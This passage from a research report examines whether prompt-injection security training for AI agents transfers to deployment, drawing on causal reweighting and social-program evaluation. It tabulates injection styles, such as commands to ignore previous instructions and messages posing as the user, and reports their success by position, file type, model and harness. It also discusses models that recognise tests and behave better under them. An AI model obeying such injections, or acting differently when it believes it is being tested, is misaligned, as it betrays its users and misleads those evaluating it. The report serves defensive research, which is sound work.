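Mou and colleagues varied the injection's position while keeping the attack style fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered the injection at the earliest available point in its task than at a later or random one. They also succeeded more often in the last writable field of a tool's response than in earlier fields. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded substantially more often when tools returned free text than when they returned structured JSON or YAML. The researchers suspect that free text lacks clear boundaries, which makes an injected sentence easier to mistake for an instruction, but they did not test this.

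The type of file that contains an injected instruction also affects whether an agent follows it. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in different files during coding tasks. An agent running GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often, on average, in documentation such as a README file as in code or data files. The researchers used only files that the agent had opened in all three of its attack-free runs, so unseen injections probably explain little of the gap. Position also affects a cruder attack, which adds a distracting problem to the user's prompt. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 60.4% with the distraction at the end of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start.

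A small study shows why the diagram needs a separate variable for whether the agent reads the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, in 20 office scenarios. An injection succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when it was in the first tool output, 4 when it was in the second, 2 when it was in the third, and none after that. Much of this drop came from runs in which the agent finished before it reached the injection. Among the runs in which the agent did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These samples are too small to tell whether position still matters once the agent has read the injection.

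The distinction matters for transfer because training could lower attack success by making an agent read less. Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which never followed an injection, partly because it was reluctant to call tools. If training had produced that reluctance, the protection would shrink in a deployment where the task requires the agent to open every email.

None of these comparisons of position and format compares a trained copy of a model with an untrained one. They show that position and format change how often attacks succeed, but not that they change the effect of training. Because the success rate varies across formats, any effect of training can't be the same across them both in percentage points and as a proportion, so at least one of the two measures needs reweighting.

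### Reweighting by workflow, location and format

Suppose the two settings share a harness, and selection nodes point only at W, A and Z. The diagram then gives

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_{w,a,z} P(y | do(x), w, a, z) P*(z | w, a) P*(a | w, do(x)) P*(w).

The first factor comes from the laboratory and the other three come from deployment: the share of each workflow, the mix of attacks each workflow attracts, and the places where those attacks appear. If attackers ignore training, do(x) drops out of the third factor, and the formula becomes the ordinary reweighting from the previous section.

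The workflow shares are easiest to defend for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that only enters invoices into one accounting system has a limited set of workflows, which its developer can identify from its logs. A general assistant's workflows change as users find new tasks for it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* therefore recommends that regulators require explicit boundaries for a system's tasks, users, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence connecting the tests to those boundaries. These boundaries overlap heavily with the variables above, and a developer who accepts them has fewer weights to estimate.

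Finer categories make the assumptions more plausible but soon leave too few runs in each one. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, used simulated data to study a related problem, the calibration of automatic judges. They divided runs into 48 cells by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each. With 600 labels, the cells that met this requirement covered an average of 20.9% of the target's runs. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80.5%. Measuring a training effect takes even more data, because each cell needs runs from both the trained and the untrained agent.

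Some gaps in support come from how an environment generator works. The generator that Mou and colleagues built prioritizes injection points that the agent reads early, and it appends each injection to an existing text field. They found that early injections succeed more often, so the average attack success rate in these environments may exceed the rate for injections spread evenly through a task. Reweighting can correct this imbalance if the test set contains enough late injections. It can't extend the results to web browsing, which the researchers left out, or provide much evidence about tasks of several hundred steps, since theirs averaged about 16.

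A developer can't reweight by every detail, so they also need grounds for ignoring some. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that could help. It makes harmless changes to an agent's environment, such as reordering fields, changing date formats or renaming parameters, and divides the agent's accuracy after the changes by its accuracy before, capping the ratio at 1. The paper studies ordinary tasks and excludes attacks, but a developer could make the same changes in attacked runs, with both a trained and an untrained agent. If the gap between the two agents stays about the same, the developer has some evidence for leaving those details out of the diagram.

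Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) point out in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* that a language model's choices can vary substantially between decision problems that differ only in presentation and have identical payoffs. Their test predicts the model's choices in a new environment from its choices in several others, then compares those predictions with ones based on data from the new environment. This measures how well behavior in one setting predicts behavior in another, so a developer studying the effect of training would have to apply the test separately to the trained and untrained copies of the model.

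### Changes that need a new experiment

A new base model changes the function that produces Y, and the old model's results cannot show how. Mou and colleagues measured these attack success rates on the same tasks, with one attack per run:

| Style of attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore all previous instructions | 1.18% | 3.53% |
| A message that poses as the user | 51.49% | 23.06% |
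| A faked conversation | 33.43% | 24.19% |
| A false rule for what counts as success | 44.82% | 36.28% |
| A supposed requirement that is not yet met | 44.96% | 63.20% |
| A message posing as the user, with a ready-made tool call | 59.14% | 32.56% |

GPT-5 is more than twice as vulnerable as Gemini 3.1 Pro to a message that poses as the user, but less vulnerable to a supposed requirement, so no single correction factor converts one column into the other.

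With a selection node on Y, a developer would have to estimate the effect from observations in the target, but one who has released only the trained copy has no untrained agents to observe there. The practical solution is to repeat the laboratory experiment with trained and untrained copies of the new model, then reweight the new results. The same applies when the developer keeps the base model but changes the training recipe.

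A harness can change how the model responds as well as what it can do. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses for personal assistants. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. NemoClaw is a version of OpenClaw with added restrictions on file and network access, which did not lower the measured rate.

The rates for each location also changed. In OpenClaw, instructions hidden in skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out procedures, succeeded 55.0% of the time and malicious emails 45.0%. In Nanobot, emails succeeded more often than skill files, at 62.5% against 50.0%. A developer who used OpenClaw's rate to predict the success of email attacks in Nanobot would expect 45.0% instead of 62.5%. Each percentage comes from at most 40 cases, so chance could explain part of the gap, but the result doesn't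 support the idea that location-specific rates carry over between harnesses.

The effect of a harness can also depend on the model inside it. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested attacks hidden in skill files and found that GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable in the coding harness OpenCode than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. In one of the two attack settings, however, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded much more often in OpenCode than in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 4.7 still had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.4 when both ran in OpenCode, so part of its advantage came from the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested compliance with banking rules, without any attacks, and found a similar pattern. Switching among five harnesses clearly changed compliance for two of four models and had no detectable effect on another, but the evidence that the harness effect differed between models was only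 suggestive (p = 0.07).

A developer may not need a new experiment to account for safeguards that act only after the model has chosen an action. Suppose the deployed harness blocks emails to unknown addresses. The developer can mark the recorded laboratory runs in which the block would have stopped the attack, then recount the successful attacks for both copies. This works if a blocked agent gives up. If it looks for another way to send the message, the recordings don't show what would have happened, and the developer has to run the agents again.

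Training can look far more effective than it is when the model recognizes tests. For example, training might cut attack success from 40% to 10% in runs where the model recognizes a test, but only from 40% to 35% in other runs. If the trained and untrained copies both recognize the test in 80% of laboratory runs, the measured reduction is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points. In deployment, the reduction is only 5 points if the model never mistakes real use for a test. The developer could correct the estimate by reweighting the runs if it could identify those without recognition, but a model may recognize a test without showing it. The runs without recognition may also differ in other ways, such as having better-disguised attacks. Collecting new runs that the model cannot distinguish from real use is more reliable.

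A changed judge affects the recorded attack success rate even when the agent's behavior stays the same. The program that checks a synthetic mailbox cannot inspect a customer's bank account, so in deployment the verdict may come from a monitoring model or a user's complaint. The judge's error rates can also differ between the trained and untrained agents within a single setting. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of runs against both agents. The judge catches 90% of successes in the untrained agent's short runs but only 60% in the trained agent's longer ones, and it raises no false alarms. The recorded rates are then 18% and 12%, so training appears to lower the attack success rate by 6 percentage points even though the true rate is unchanged.

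Ameur and colleagues show that correcting every agent's score with the same pair of error rates gives the right answer only if the judge's average error on that agent's runs matches the one those rates imply. They recommend having people label a random sample of runs, where each run's probability of selection is known. The resulting estimate is unbiased even if the statistical model that fills in the missing labels is wrong.

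### Attacks that respond to training

GPT-5's results in the table above show how much the attack mix can change the success rate for the same model on the same tasks. If attackers used the six styles equally often, they would succeed in 39.2% of runs. If 90% of attacks used the weakest style and 10% the strongest, the rate would be 7.0%. If all attacks used the strongest, it would be 59.1%. These rates measure attack success but can't show how much security training changed it, because there is no version of GPT-5 without that training to compare them with.

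To see how the mix of attacks changes the effect of training, suppose a laboratory tests one crude and one refined attack. Training cuts the crude attack's success rate from 20% to 2% and the refined attack's from 60% to 40%. In deployment, crude attacks work well enough against untrained agents that attackers use them 90% of the time, so the overall success rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24%. With the same mix, the trained agents' rate would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8%, so training would seem to remove 18.2 percentage points.

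But attackers who face trained agents soon find that crude attacks rarely work. If they switch to an even mix of crude and refined attacks, the success rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 21%, only 3 points below the rate against untrained agents. If they use the refined attack 70% of the time, the success rate rises to 28.6%, above the untrained rate, even though training makes both attacks less likely to succeed.

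This calculation uses the formula for a covariate that the treatment changes:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_a P(y | do(x), a) P*(a | x).

It requires the mix of attacks that trained agents face in deployment and the mix that untrained agents face. Even then, the result is a rate per attacked run, which leaves out the attackers who gave up. If refined attacks take more work, training may reduce the number of successful attacks even as the share that succeed goes up. A developer who cares about total harm therefore needs to know the number of attacks as well as their mix.

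The developer could use logs to estimate the mix of attack styles used against trained agents. If the harness stores every tool output the agent reads, the developer can search a random sample of runs for injected instructions and count them by wording and goal. An automatic search will tend to miss injections unlike the ones it was built to find, and the ones it misses may also be the most likely to fool the agent. Human readers would catch more, but if attacks are rare, they would have to read many harmless runs. Any style that appears in the logs but not in the laboratory is outside the source's support, and someone has to test it on both copies before the formula can include it.

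The mix of injections that attackers would use against untrained agents is harder to measure. Running an untrained copy on a sample of deployment tasks doesn't reveal it, because the copy would meet injections written for the trained agent. Logs from before the trained agent's release may help, but attackers' methods also change over time for unrelated reasons. Developers could also leave untrained decoy agents, with no real user data, where attackers can reach them. This would work only if attackers met the decoys often enough to learn how they respond and couldn't tell that they were decoys.

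The formula also assumes that training and attacks have no common cause in deployment. This assumption fails when attackers look for weakly protected targets, because companies that skip security training often have poor protection in general. Suppose careful and careless companies account for equal numbers of attacked runs, and trained agents handle 80% of these runs at careful companies and 20% at careless ones. Skilled attackers prefer careless companies, so refined attacks make up 60% of the attacks there and 10% at careful companies, whether or not the agent is trained.

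In the combined logs, refined attacks make up 20% of attacks on trained agents and 50% of attacks on untrained ones. The mix depends only on the company, so this difference doesn't show that training drives skilled attackers away. Refined attacks would make up 35% of the total whether every agent had the training or none did. With that share and the success rates above, attacks succeed against 34% of untrained agents and 15.3% of trained ones, a reduction of 18.7 points. Using the shares in the logs, the formula instead predicts 40% and 9.6%, which overstates the reduction as 30.4 points. The bias can also go the other way. Banks may be more likely than most companies both to pay for training and to attract skilled attackers, in which case the logs would make training look less useful than it is.

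If the developer knows how well each company is protected, it can apply the formula separately to well and poorly protected companies and average the results. Otherwise, it can release the trained version to a random half of its customers, so that nothing about a customer affects which version it gets. If the developer could detect successful attacks reliably, it could then compare attack success between the two halves directly. The formula is still useful when successes are hard to detect but injections are easy to find in the logs.

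Random release has its own weakness. An attacker who plants an injection on a public web page targets every agent that visits, trained or not. If half of those agents are untrained, crude attacks may remain worthwhile, and the trained agents will face them too. The experiment therefore measures the effect of training when half the agents have it, and attackers may behave differently once nearly all of them do.

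Sorting attacks by style also fails when an attacker keeps revising one injection against one agent until it succeeds. The final version may belong to a style the laboratory tested, but the attacker chose it from many others because this agent failed to resist it, so the laboratory's average for that style no longer applies. The developer has to let attackers revise their injections against the trained and untrained copies separately.

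## What program evaluation has learned about results that failed to repeat elsewhere

Economists who evaluate social programs often have to predict how a program tested in one place will do in another. They have repeated a few programs, involving teachers, electricity customers and job seekers, often enough to check such predictions. Several of the reasons the predictions failed could also apply to security training.

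### The same program under a different organization

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would hire primary school teachers on fixed-term contracts, without the job security of the civil service. Earlier trials in India and western Kenya had found that contract teachers raised test scores. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it mattered who ran the program by randomly dividing 192 schools into three equal groups. One group got a contract teacher through the government, another got one on the same contract through the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third got none.

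After 17 months, pupils in the charity's schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in the schools without a contract teacher. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.) Pupils in the government's schools scored only 0.02 higher.

These figures adjust for the schools' scores before the program. Without that adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, which are statistically indistinguishable. There is good reason to adjust, because the government's schools happened to start with somewhat higher scores. Even with the adjustment, the 95% confidence interval for the government's effect runs from about −0.16 to 0.20, so the program may have helped there too.

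Bold and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Contract teachers are supposed to work harder because they can lose their jobs. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 more contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent posts for them. Teachers in the trial's government schools may have concluded that their own jobs were safe. The government also paid its teachers later than the charity did, and pupils' scores improved less where the delays were longer.

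Location seems to have mattered less. *Scaling Up What Works* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, compared the effects across different parts of Kenya and found no geographic reason to doubt the earlier trials. Even careful reweighting of those trials to match Kenya's schools and pupils would not have accounted for the change of employer.

Vivalt (2020) found in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* that, across many kinds of development program, government-run versions had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the studies. Effects also varied widely between studies, although study characteristics accounted for an appreciable part of the variation. The project, described in *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us*, began with about 600 papers on 20 types of program. This comparison is broader than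 the Kenyan trial, which assigned schools to the government at random, but it is less conclusive about the cause because governments may choose different programs or work in harder places.

In security training, the implementer is the team that applies the training recipe. A research group may show that a recipe works on one model, and then a product team may apply it to another model and mix it with other training. To make a comparison like Vivalt's, researchers could collect published results for many defenses and check whether each one works as well for other teams as it did for its inventors.

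### Who chose the sites

The American company Opower mails households a letter that compares their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggests ways to save. The letter varies little from place to place, and most of the electric utilities that bought the program ran it as a randomized trial. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyzed 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households.

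In the first ten trials, the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households in those trials to predict the average effect in the next 101 trials. Allcott made one prediction by assuming that the effect varied linearly with household characteristics such as house size and heating type, and the other by reweighting the early households to match the averages at the later sites, much as the transport formulas do. The predictions were about 1.9% and 1.7%, but the actual average was 1.26%. For a nationwide program, errors of this size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

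The straight-line adjustment made the prediction worse. Electrically heated homes saved about one percentage point more than others, and they made up 36% of homes at the later sites but only 12% at the early ones. Allowing for this raised the predicted effect by 0.24 points, but the true effect fell. The adjustment for heating was reasonable, but other differences between the early and later sites outweighed it. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site had no positive correlation with the results.

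Allcott uses the term site selection bias for cases where a site's chance of adopting or evaluating a program is related to how well the program works there. In the energy-saving program he studied, utilities often started with the households that used the most electricity, which had more to save. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded customers adopted the program sooner, and those customers responded more strongly. For-profit utilities mostly joined later and saw smaller effects. Even so, the measured characteristics of the utilities explained slightly less than a third of the decline in effects over time.

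Medical trials can select their sites even more openly. Allcott cites two 1990s trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Both admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were favorable and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part in the trials.

For security training, developers choose the sites when they decide which environments to simulate and which customers get the agent first. They may prefer tasks that the agent already does well and whose outcomes a program can check, and training may work better on those tasks than on others. Early results could also understate the benefit of training elsewhere, if the first customers have strict permissions that already stop most attacks and leave less for training to prevent.

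### Predicting results from the people in the program

One program's results can poorly predict another's because the participants differ or because the programs do. Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer (2005), in *Predicting the efficacy of future training programs using past experiences*, separated the two causes using data from randomized trials of job training in San Diego, Baltimore, Arkansas and Virginia. Their main sample was 7,916 women on welfare, all with children aged six or older. The programs ranged from a $118 course in Arkansas, mostly job-search help, to a $953 one in Baltimore that included on-the-job training.

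The researchers began with the control groups, which received no training at any site. To predict what San Diego's controls would earn, they matched each woman with the most similar control from the other three sites, then adjusted for remaining differences, including local job markets. Since none of these women had been trained, a wrong prediction had to come from differences in the women or their surroundings. The researchers then repeated the procedure for the trainees. If the predictions worked for the controls but failed for the trainees, the likely cause would be differences in training between the sites.

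Predictions were more accurate for women who had worked in the previous year. In San Diego, the first-year error was $181 for controls who had worked (5% of their average earnings) and $285 for those who had not (28% of theirs). Across the four sites, predictions were about as accurate for trainees as for controls, so Hotz and colleagues concluded that differences between the programs mattered little. An earlier version of the paper had attributed the prediction failures to those differences.

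A method can predict earnings to within a few percent and still miss the whole effect of training, which is what the trials were meant to measure. In the San Diego trial, training raised first-year earnings by an estimated $290 among women who had worked recently. Predictions from the other sites' data were $181 too low for the controls' earnings and $460 too low for the trainees', so they would have put the effect $279 too low, at almost nothing. Chance could account for any of these figures, including the $290.

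Using several sites reduced the error. For the same San Diego controls, it was $181 with three sites and $1,278 with Arkansas alone, probably because the three sites together included more women like those in San Diego.

*From Local to Global* (Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii, 2015) used census data from around the world to repeat one natural experiment 166 times, measuring how the sexes of a family's children affect whether the parents have more children and whether they work. Characteristics of the setting as a whole reduced prediction errors more than characteristics of individuals did. For agents, this is a reason to record details of the harness and the customer's business as well as of each run.

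A developer can use the untrained copy of an agent as the control group. The developer runs it on recorded deployment tasks with planted attacks and checks whether reweighted laboratory results predict how often the attacks succeed. If the results don't predict this, there is little reason to trust the prediction for the trained copy either.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the effect of training will carry over. Allcott points out that predicting outcomes accurately for untreated people is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the effect accurately. The check was almost uninformative for the energy letters, because a household's electricity use without the letter depends largely on the weather, while the letter's effect depends on many other things.

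### Supporting factors

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright objects to treating trial results as general facts about a program. She distinguishes the claim that a treatment works somewhere from the claim that "it will work for us" (Cartwright 2011). One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons because they all have the same charge, but many causal relationships depend on how several factors combine in one place.

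*Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) sets two conditions for using a result from one setting as evidence about another. The program must be able to play the same causal role in both settings, and at least some people in the new setting must have all the supporting factors it needs. *Evidence alone is not enough* (Hardie and Cartwright, 2012) discusses California's attempt to repeat Tennessee's success with smaller school classes. Smaller classes require more rooms and more good teachers, so California needed enough of both, which officials could not have learned from the Tennessee result alone.

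In the Kenyan trial, Bold and colleagues also tested some supporting factors directly by randomly varying the teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether the school's management committee was trained to oversee them. Higher pay appeared to help only where the committee had been trained, and the government's national program left out that training. Among schools with both higher pay and a trained committee, government schools did best when officials hired the teacher centrally, gaining 0.53 standard deviations, while the charity's schools did best when the school did the hiring, gaining 0.81. Each of those combinations had only four schools, so the exact figures are unreliable.

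A supporting factor is easy to overlook when it is present throughout the source setting. Suppose training teaches an agent to ignore instructions inside blocks marked as untrusted, and the laboratory harness marks every tool output. Training cuts attack success from 40% to 10%. In deployment, half of the attacked runs use tools whose output is unmarked. Training has no effect on those runs, so attacks on them still succeed 40% of the time. The trained agent's overall rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%, so training lowers the rate by 15 percentage points instead of 30.

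To find this gap in support, someone has to suspect that the marking matters, remove it, and test both copies again. More laboratory runs with the marking in place would not reveal the gap. Hardie and Cartwright recommend finding such factors by asking how and why the program originally worked. This is sound advice, but it doesn't tell anyone when the list of factors is complete, and a missing supporting factor is as hard to notice as a missing arrow in a selection diagram.

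### Four kinds of external validity and a test of the sign

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity into much the same four kinds as the textbook definition given earlier: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The energy trial results failed to repeat mainly because the populations and contexts changed, since the letter stayed nearly the same. The Kenyan case is harder to classify. The contracts were the same on paper, but a contract the teacher doesn't expect anyone to enforce is arguably a different treatment.

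Job training in Baltimore shows why outcomes need their own category. In the first year, it raised the share of women with jobs by 5 percentage points, but its estimated effect on earnings was −$100, indistinguishable from zero. Security training might likewise reduce successful injections without reducing customers' losses, if the remaining attacks are the costly ones.

When the size of an effect is too hard to predict, Egami and Hartman suggest testing whether it keeps its sign. Researchers deliberately vary the populations, treatments, outcomes or contexts, check each variation for an effect with the expected sign, and combine the p-values. A p-value is the probability that, if there were no effect, the result would be at least as favorable as the one observed.

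Suppose a developer tests trained and untrained copies of an agent in four separate environments and gets one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20 when testing whether training helps. To test whether it helps in at least three of the four, the developer sets aside the two smallest p-values and combines the other two with Fisher's method, which the appendix to *Elements of External Validity* covers. Their product is q = 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, and the combined p-value is q(1 − ln q) = 0.026, which is good evidence that training helps in at least three environments. The test for all four environments uses only the largest p-value, 0.20, which is weak evidence that training helps in every one.

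Fisher's method assumes that the tests are independent, so the environments should not share runs. The result also covers only the environments tested. Extending it to a fifth means assuming that nothing about the fifth reverses the effect. A developer whose training passes the test can say that the training probably helps, but not whether it prevents enough attacks to justify giving the agent access to a bank account.

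### Trials at many sites

Defenders of randomized trials reply that researchers can use trials to measure how much effects vary instead of assuming that they are constant. Bold and colleagues make this argument about their own study, which randomized the difference that had worried critics of earlier trials. A large sample alone is not enough, though. The first ten energy trials included half a million households, but their results were still misleading because the trials covered only ten sites, which were not chosen at random.

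Allcott used the 111 completed trials to compare ways of choosing sites. The average effect across randomly chosen sites approached the overall average as the number of sites grew. When sites were added in the order they actually joined, the average remained less accurate until only the last 10 to 30 were missing. Abandoning randomization within each site to save money would not have helped, because trials elsewhere predicted a site's effect better than non-randomized estimates from the site itself.

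Such studies are expensive, and Allcott notes that researchers rarely test the same program at more than a handful of sites. The Kenyan study tested roughly 15,000 pupils in eight provinces, but in any one arm it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. The effect it found for the charity was 0.18. Sites can also refuse to take part. When researchers evaluating a US job-training law approached about 200 training centers, only 16 agreed. With an average of 270 people per center, the researchers could not rule out that the effect was the same at every center.

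Agents are easier to study than pupils in some ways, because developers can copy a model and do extra runs with little effort. But a thousand environments from one generator may share the same patterns, so a developer may learn little more about deployment from them than from a few. It is harder to get a varied sample of real workflows, which requires customers who agree to have attacks planted in copies of their mailboxes.

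The comparison with social programs fails for attackers because they search for ways around training, whereas schools don't try to defeat a new teacher. Kenya's teachers' union did react to the national program, but it was bargaining over jobs and pay, not searching for lessons that would fail. Because attackers adapt, even a perfectly random sample of today's workflows would miss the attacks they have yet to write.

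## Experiments that train and test in synthesized environments

Mou and colleagues trained copies of the same models with and without attacks to measure the effect of exposure to attacks. The training took place in environments generated almost entirely by language models.

### How ToolHazard generates environments and attacks

The process starts from ordinary tool-use tasks in two public collections, ToolACE and API-Bank. For each task, a language model infers what kind of system the task would take place in, such as a hospital's billing system. The model lists the data, rules and operations that system would need, then writes the system as a Python program whose functions become the agent's tools. A second model tests the tools with valid and invalid inputs, and a third checks the results against the program's code. The researchers discard environments that fail too many checks.

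Next, a model fills each environment with starting data and writes a long task that depends on that data. It also breaks the task into conditions and writes a short function to test each one at the end of the run. If the user wants to move an appointment, one function might check for the new booking and another might check that the old one is gone. An agent's score is the share of these functions that pass.

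To place an attack, the system looks for text fields that one tool can write to and another can read. It keeps the fields that an agent reads when doing the task with no attack present, and prioritizes those it reads earliest. A model then generates a harmful task that the agent could carry out with the available tools, puts it in one of the six attack styles compared earlier, and adds it to the text already in the field. Another set of functions checks whether the agent carried out the harmful task.

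Because of this selection, agents usually read the injection, and the experiment mostly measures what they do next. But the selection doesn't account for who could have written to the field. In one published example, the injection is in a hospital patient's medical history, which a stranger normally couldn't edit. Attackers in deployment may be able to write to quite different fields.

The researchers generated 191 environments and split them into 140 for training and 51 for testing. After they removed those without a usable injection point, 60 training and 28 test environments remained. Each training environment has five tasks, and combining these 300 tasks with six attack styles gave 1,800 attacked cases, of which 1,040 were valid. The test set has 87 tasks. Three master's students reviewed the test environments and judged more than 99% of the candidate tasks solvable. Their verdicts on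 sample runs matched those of the checking functions more than 95% of the time. Generating an environment cost about $0.59 and an attack about $0.05, so cost is unlikely to limit the size of such datasets.

### Separating the attacks from the practice

Training has two stages. In the first, the agent imitates successful runs from 711 of the cases, with the attacks removed. In the second, it trains by reinforcement learning on the other 329 cases, with the attacks present. The reward, as described earlier, is the user's task score minus the attacker's. This stage lasts at most 50 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks.

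Only the second stage exposes the agent to attacks, so the comparison version went through both stages in clean environments. Mou and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tested every version on their own benchmark and on AgentDojo. Their benchmark uses static attacks with one attempt per case, and AgentDojo's basic test also uses one wording per case. The task completion figures measure utility under attack, not benign utility.

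| Model and training | Own benchmark: user tasks completed | Own benchmark: attack success | AgentDojo: user tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.19% | 25.05% | 30.03% | 14.23% |
| Imitation only | 67.29% | 29.88% | 37.93% | 14.65% |
| Both stages, clean | 68.87% | 32.41% | 40.14% | 13.07% |
| Both stages, with attacks | 70.68% | 22.76% | 41.73% | 7.17% |
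| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.64% | 36.10% | 43.05% | 29.16% |
| Imitation only | 74.20% | 22.53% | 45.83% | 27.78% |
| Both stages, clean | 73.93% | 19.27% | 46.53% | 27.08% |
| Both stages, with attacks | 75.94% | 18.06% | 52.08% | 18.34% |

On the researchers' own benchmark, comparing the trained agent only with the original model would overstate the effect of exposure to attacks for the 8B model and understate it for the 4B model. For the 8B model, the full training halved attack success, from 36.10% to 18.06%. Clean training alone lowered it to 19.27%, so exposure to attacks accounts for only 1.21 points of the 18-point drop. For the 4B model, the full training lowered attack success only from 25.05% to 22.76%, but clean training alone raised it to 32.41%, so exposure to attacks accounts for a 9.65-point reduction.

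Attack success against the 4B model probably rose because clean training made the model more competent, nearly doubling the share of user tasks it completed. It is less clear why the same training made the 8B model safer. Perhaps the 8B model was already competent and learned to stick to the user's task.

The 8B model's 1.21-point difference could easily be due to chance. Each version had about 520 attacked runs, from 87 tasks and six attack styles. If we treat those runs as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 6 points to a harm of 3 or 4. The 4B model's 9.65-point difference is well outside that margin, although a second training run might have given a different result.

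On AgentDojo, clean training lowered attack success by only 1 or 2 points, and exposure to attacks lowered it by a further 5.90 points for the 4B model and 8.74 for the 8B model. The 8B model appears to have gained more on this unfamiliar benchmark than on the one that resembled its training. But its AgentDojo result may come from fewer cases than the 4B model's. Seven of its eight AgentDojo figures match, within rounding, a whole number of cases out of 144, the size of the banking domain. The 4B model's figures do not. If the 8B model ran only the banking tasks, the improvement amounts to about 13 cases, and its robustness in the other three domains is unknown.

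### What the tests held out

A low attack success rate in new environments is more informative if the attacks are new as well. Mou and colleagues therefore trained another version of the 8B model on three attack styles and tested it on the other three. Attacks in these held-out styles succeeded 37.19% of the time against the original model, 28.75% after clean training, 26.92% after training on the three other styles, and 25.45% after training on all six. Most of the improvement again came from clean training. Training on the other styles lowered the rate by a further 1.83 points, and including the test styles lowered it by another 1.47. With about 260 runs per version, both of these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

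The held-out styles were not entirely new, because two of them, the faked conversation and the message with a ready-made tool call, share whole sentences with one of the training styles. The original 8B model's attack success on the three held-out styles also averages 37.19% in this experiment but 51.9% in the main evaluation. The difference is unexplained, but the two experiments probably differed in some setting. The four versions' rates can still be compared with each other, but not with those in the main evaluation.

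The same generator made the training and test environments, so any patterns in its output appear in both. Mou and colleagues describe the two sets as disjoint, but their published lists both include an environment called EcommerceProductReviewSystem. Two different programs could share this name, and even a true duplicate would affect only one of 28 test environments. More than half of the test environments concern health or fitness, while most of the training environments are business, software or media systems.

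Similar subjects in training and testing may not matter much. The generator seems to be the one built for *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) to teach ordinary tool use, since both projects drew on the same two task collections and ended up with 191 environments. *EnvScaler* ranked its environments by how closely their topics and tools resembled those of an outside benchmark. Training on the more similar half and on the less similar half produced nearly the same score, and both beat the original model. So for ordinary tool use, the agents were learning something more general than the subject matter. A shared generator is harder to rule out as a cause of success, because it may word records, arrange fields and place injections the same way whatever the subject.

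AgentDojo avoids this problem because a different team designed it by hand, but its attacks overlap with those in ToolHazard's training. AgentDojo provides four attack wordings. The standard one, a message that pretends to come from the user, is almost identical to one of ToolHazard's six templates, and another matches the core of a second template nearly word for word. If the AgentDojo test used the standard attack, the trained agents faced unfamiliar tools and data but a familiar injection. In the selection diagram, the test would then cover a change in workflow and location but hardly any change in the attack.

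Mou and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their environments may lack the quirks and rare failures of real company systems, and they cover only the kinds of task found in the two original collections. The six attack styles are fixed, and the system can't discover new ones. The researchers leave attacks found in real use to future work. They also left out larger models because of the computing cost. That omission matters because the effect of exposure on their benchmark differed so much between 4B and 8B that neither result is a good guide to a frontier model. The evidence supports only the claim that, for the 4B model, practicing against known static attacks made those attacks less likely to succeed in new environments from the same generator.

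Hashmi and colleagues tested their web agent outside its synthetic environment, but only without attacks. In a real browser, the attack-free stage of training raised the share of forms the agent submitted correctly from 25.56% to 44.44%. They ran all the attacks inside the world model that predicts web pages. There, when Kimi-K3, a frontier model not used in training, made one injection per run, the agent completed 30.72% of its tasks, compared with 23.00% for the original model.

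The world model also turns the attacker's request into a plausible notice on the page, and it may soften or drop a request that seems implausible. It sometimes removes a button the task requires, which could make the task impossible even if the agent resists the attack. The browser test is therefore good evidence that ordinary skill carries over from simulated pages to real ones, but it doesn't show whether resistance to injections does.

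### More attacks or more kinds of attack

Developers often train one model to find attacks and then train the agent on those attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacking model with a higher success rate supplies better training material, using two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

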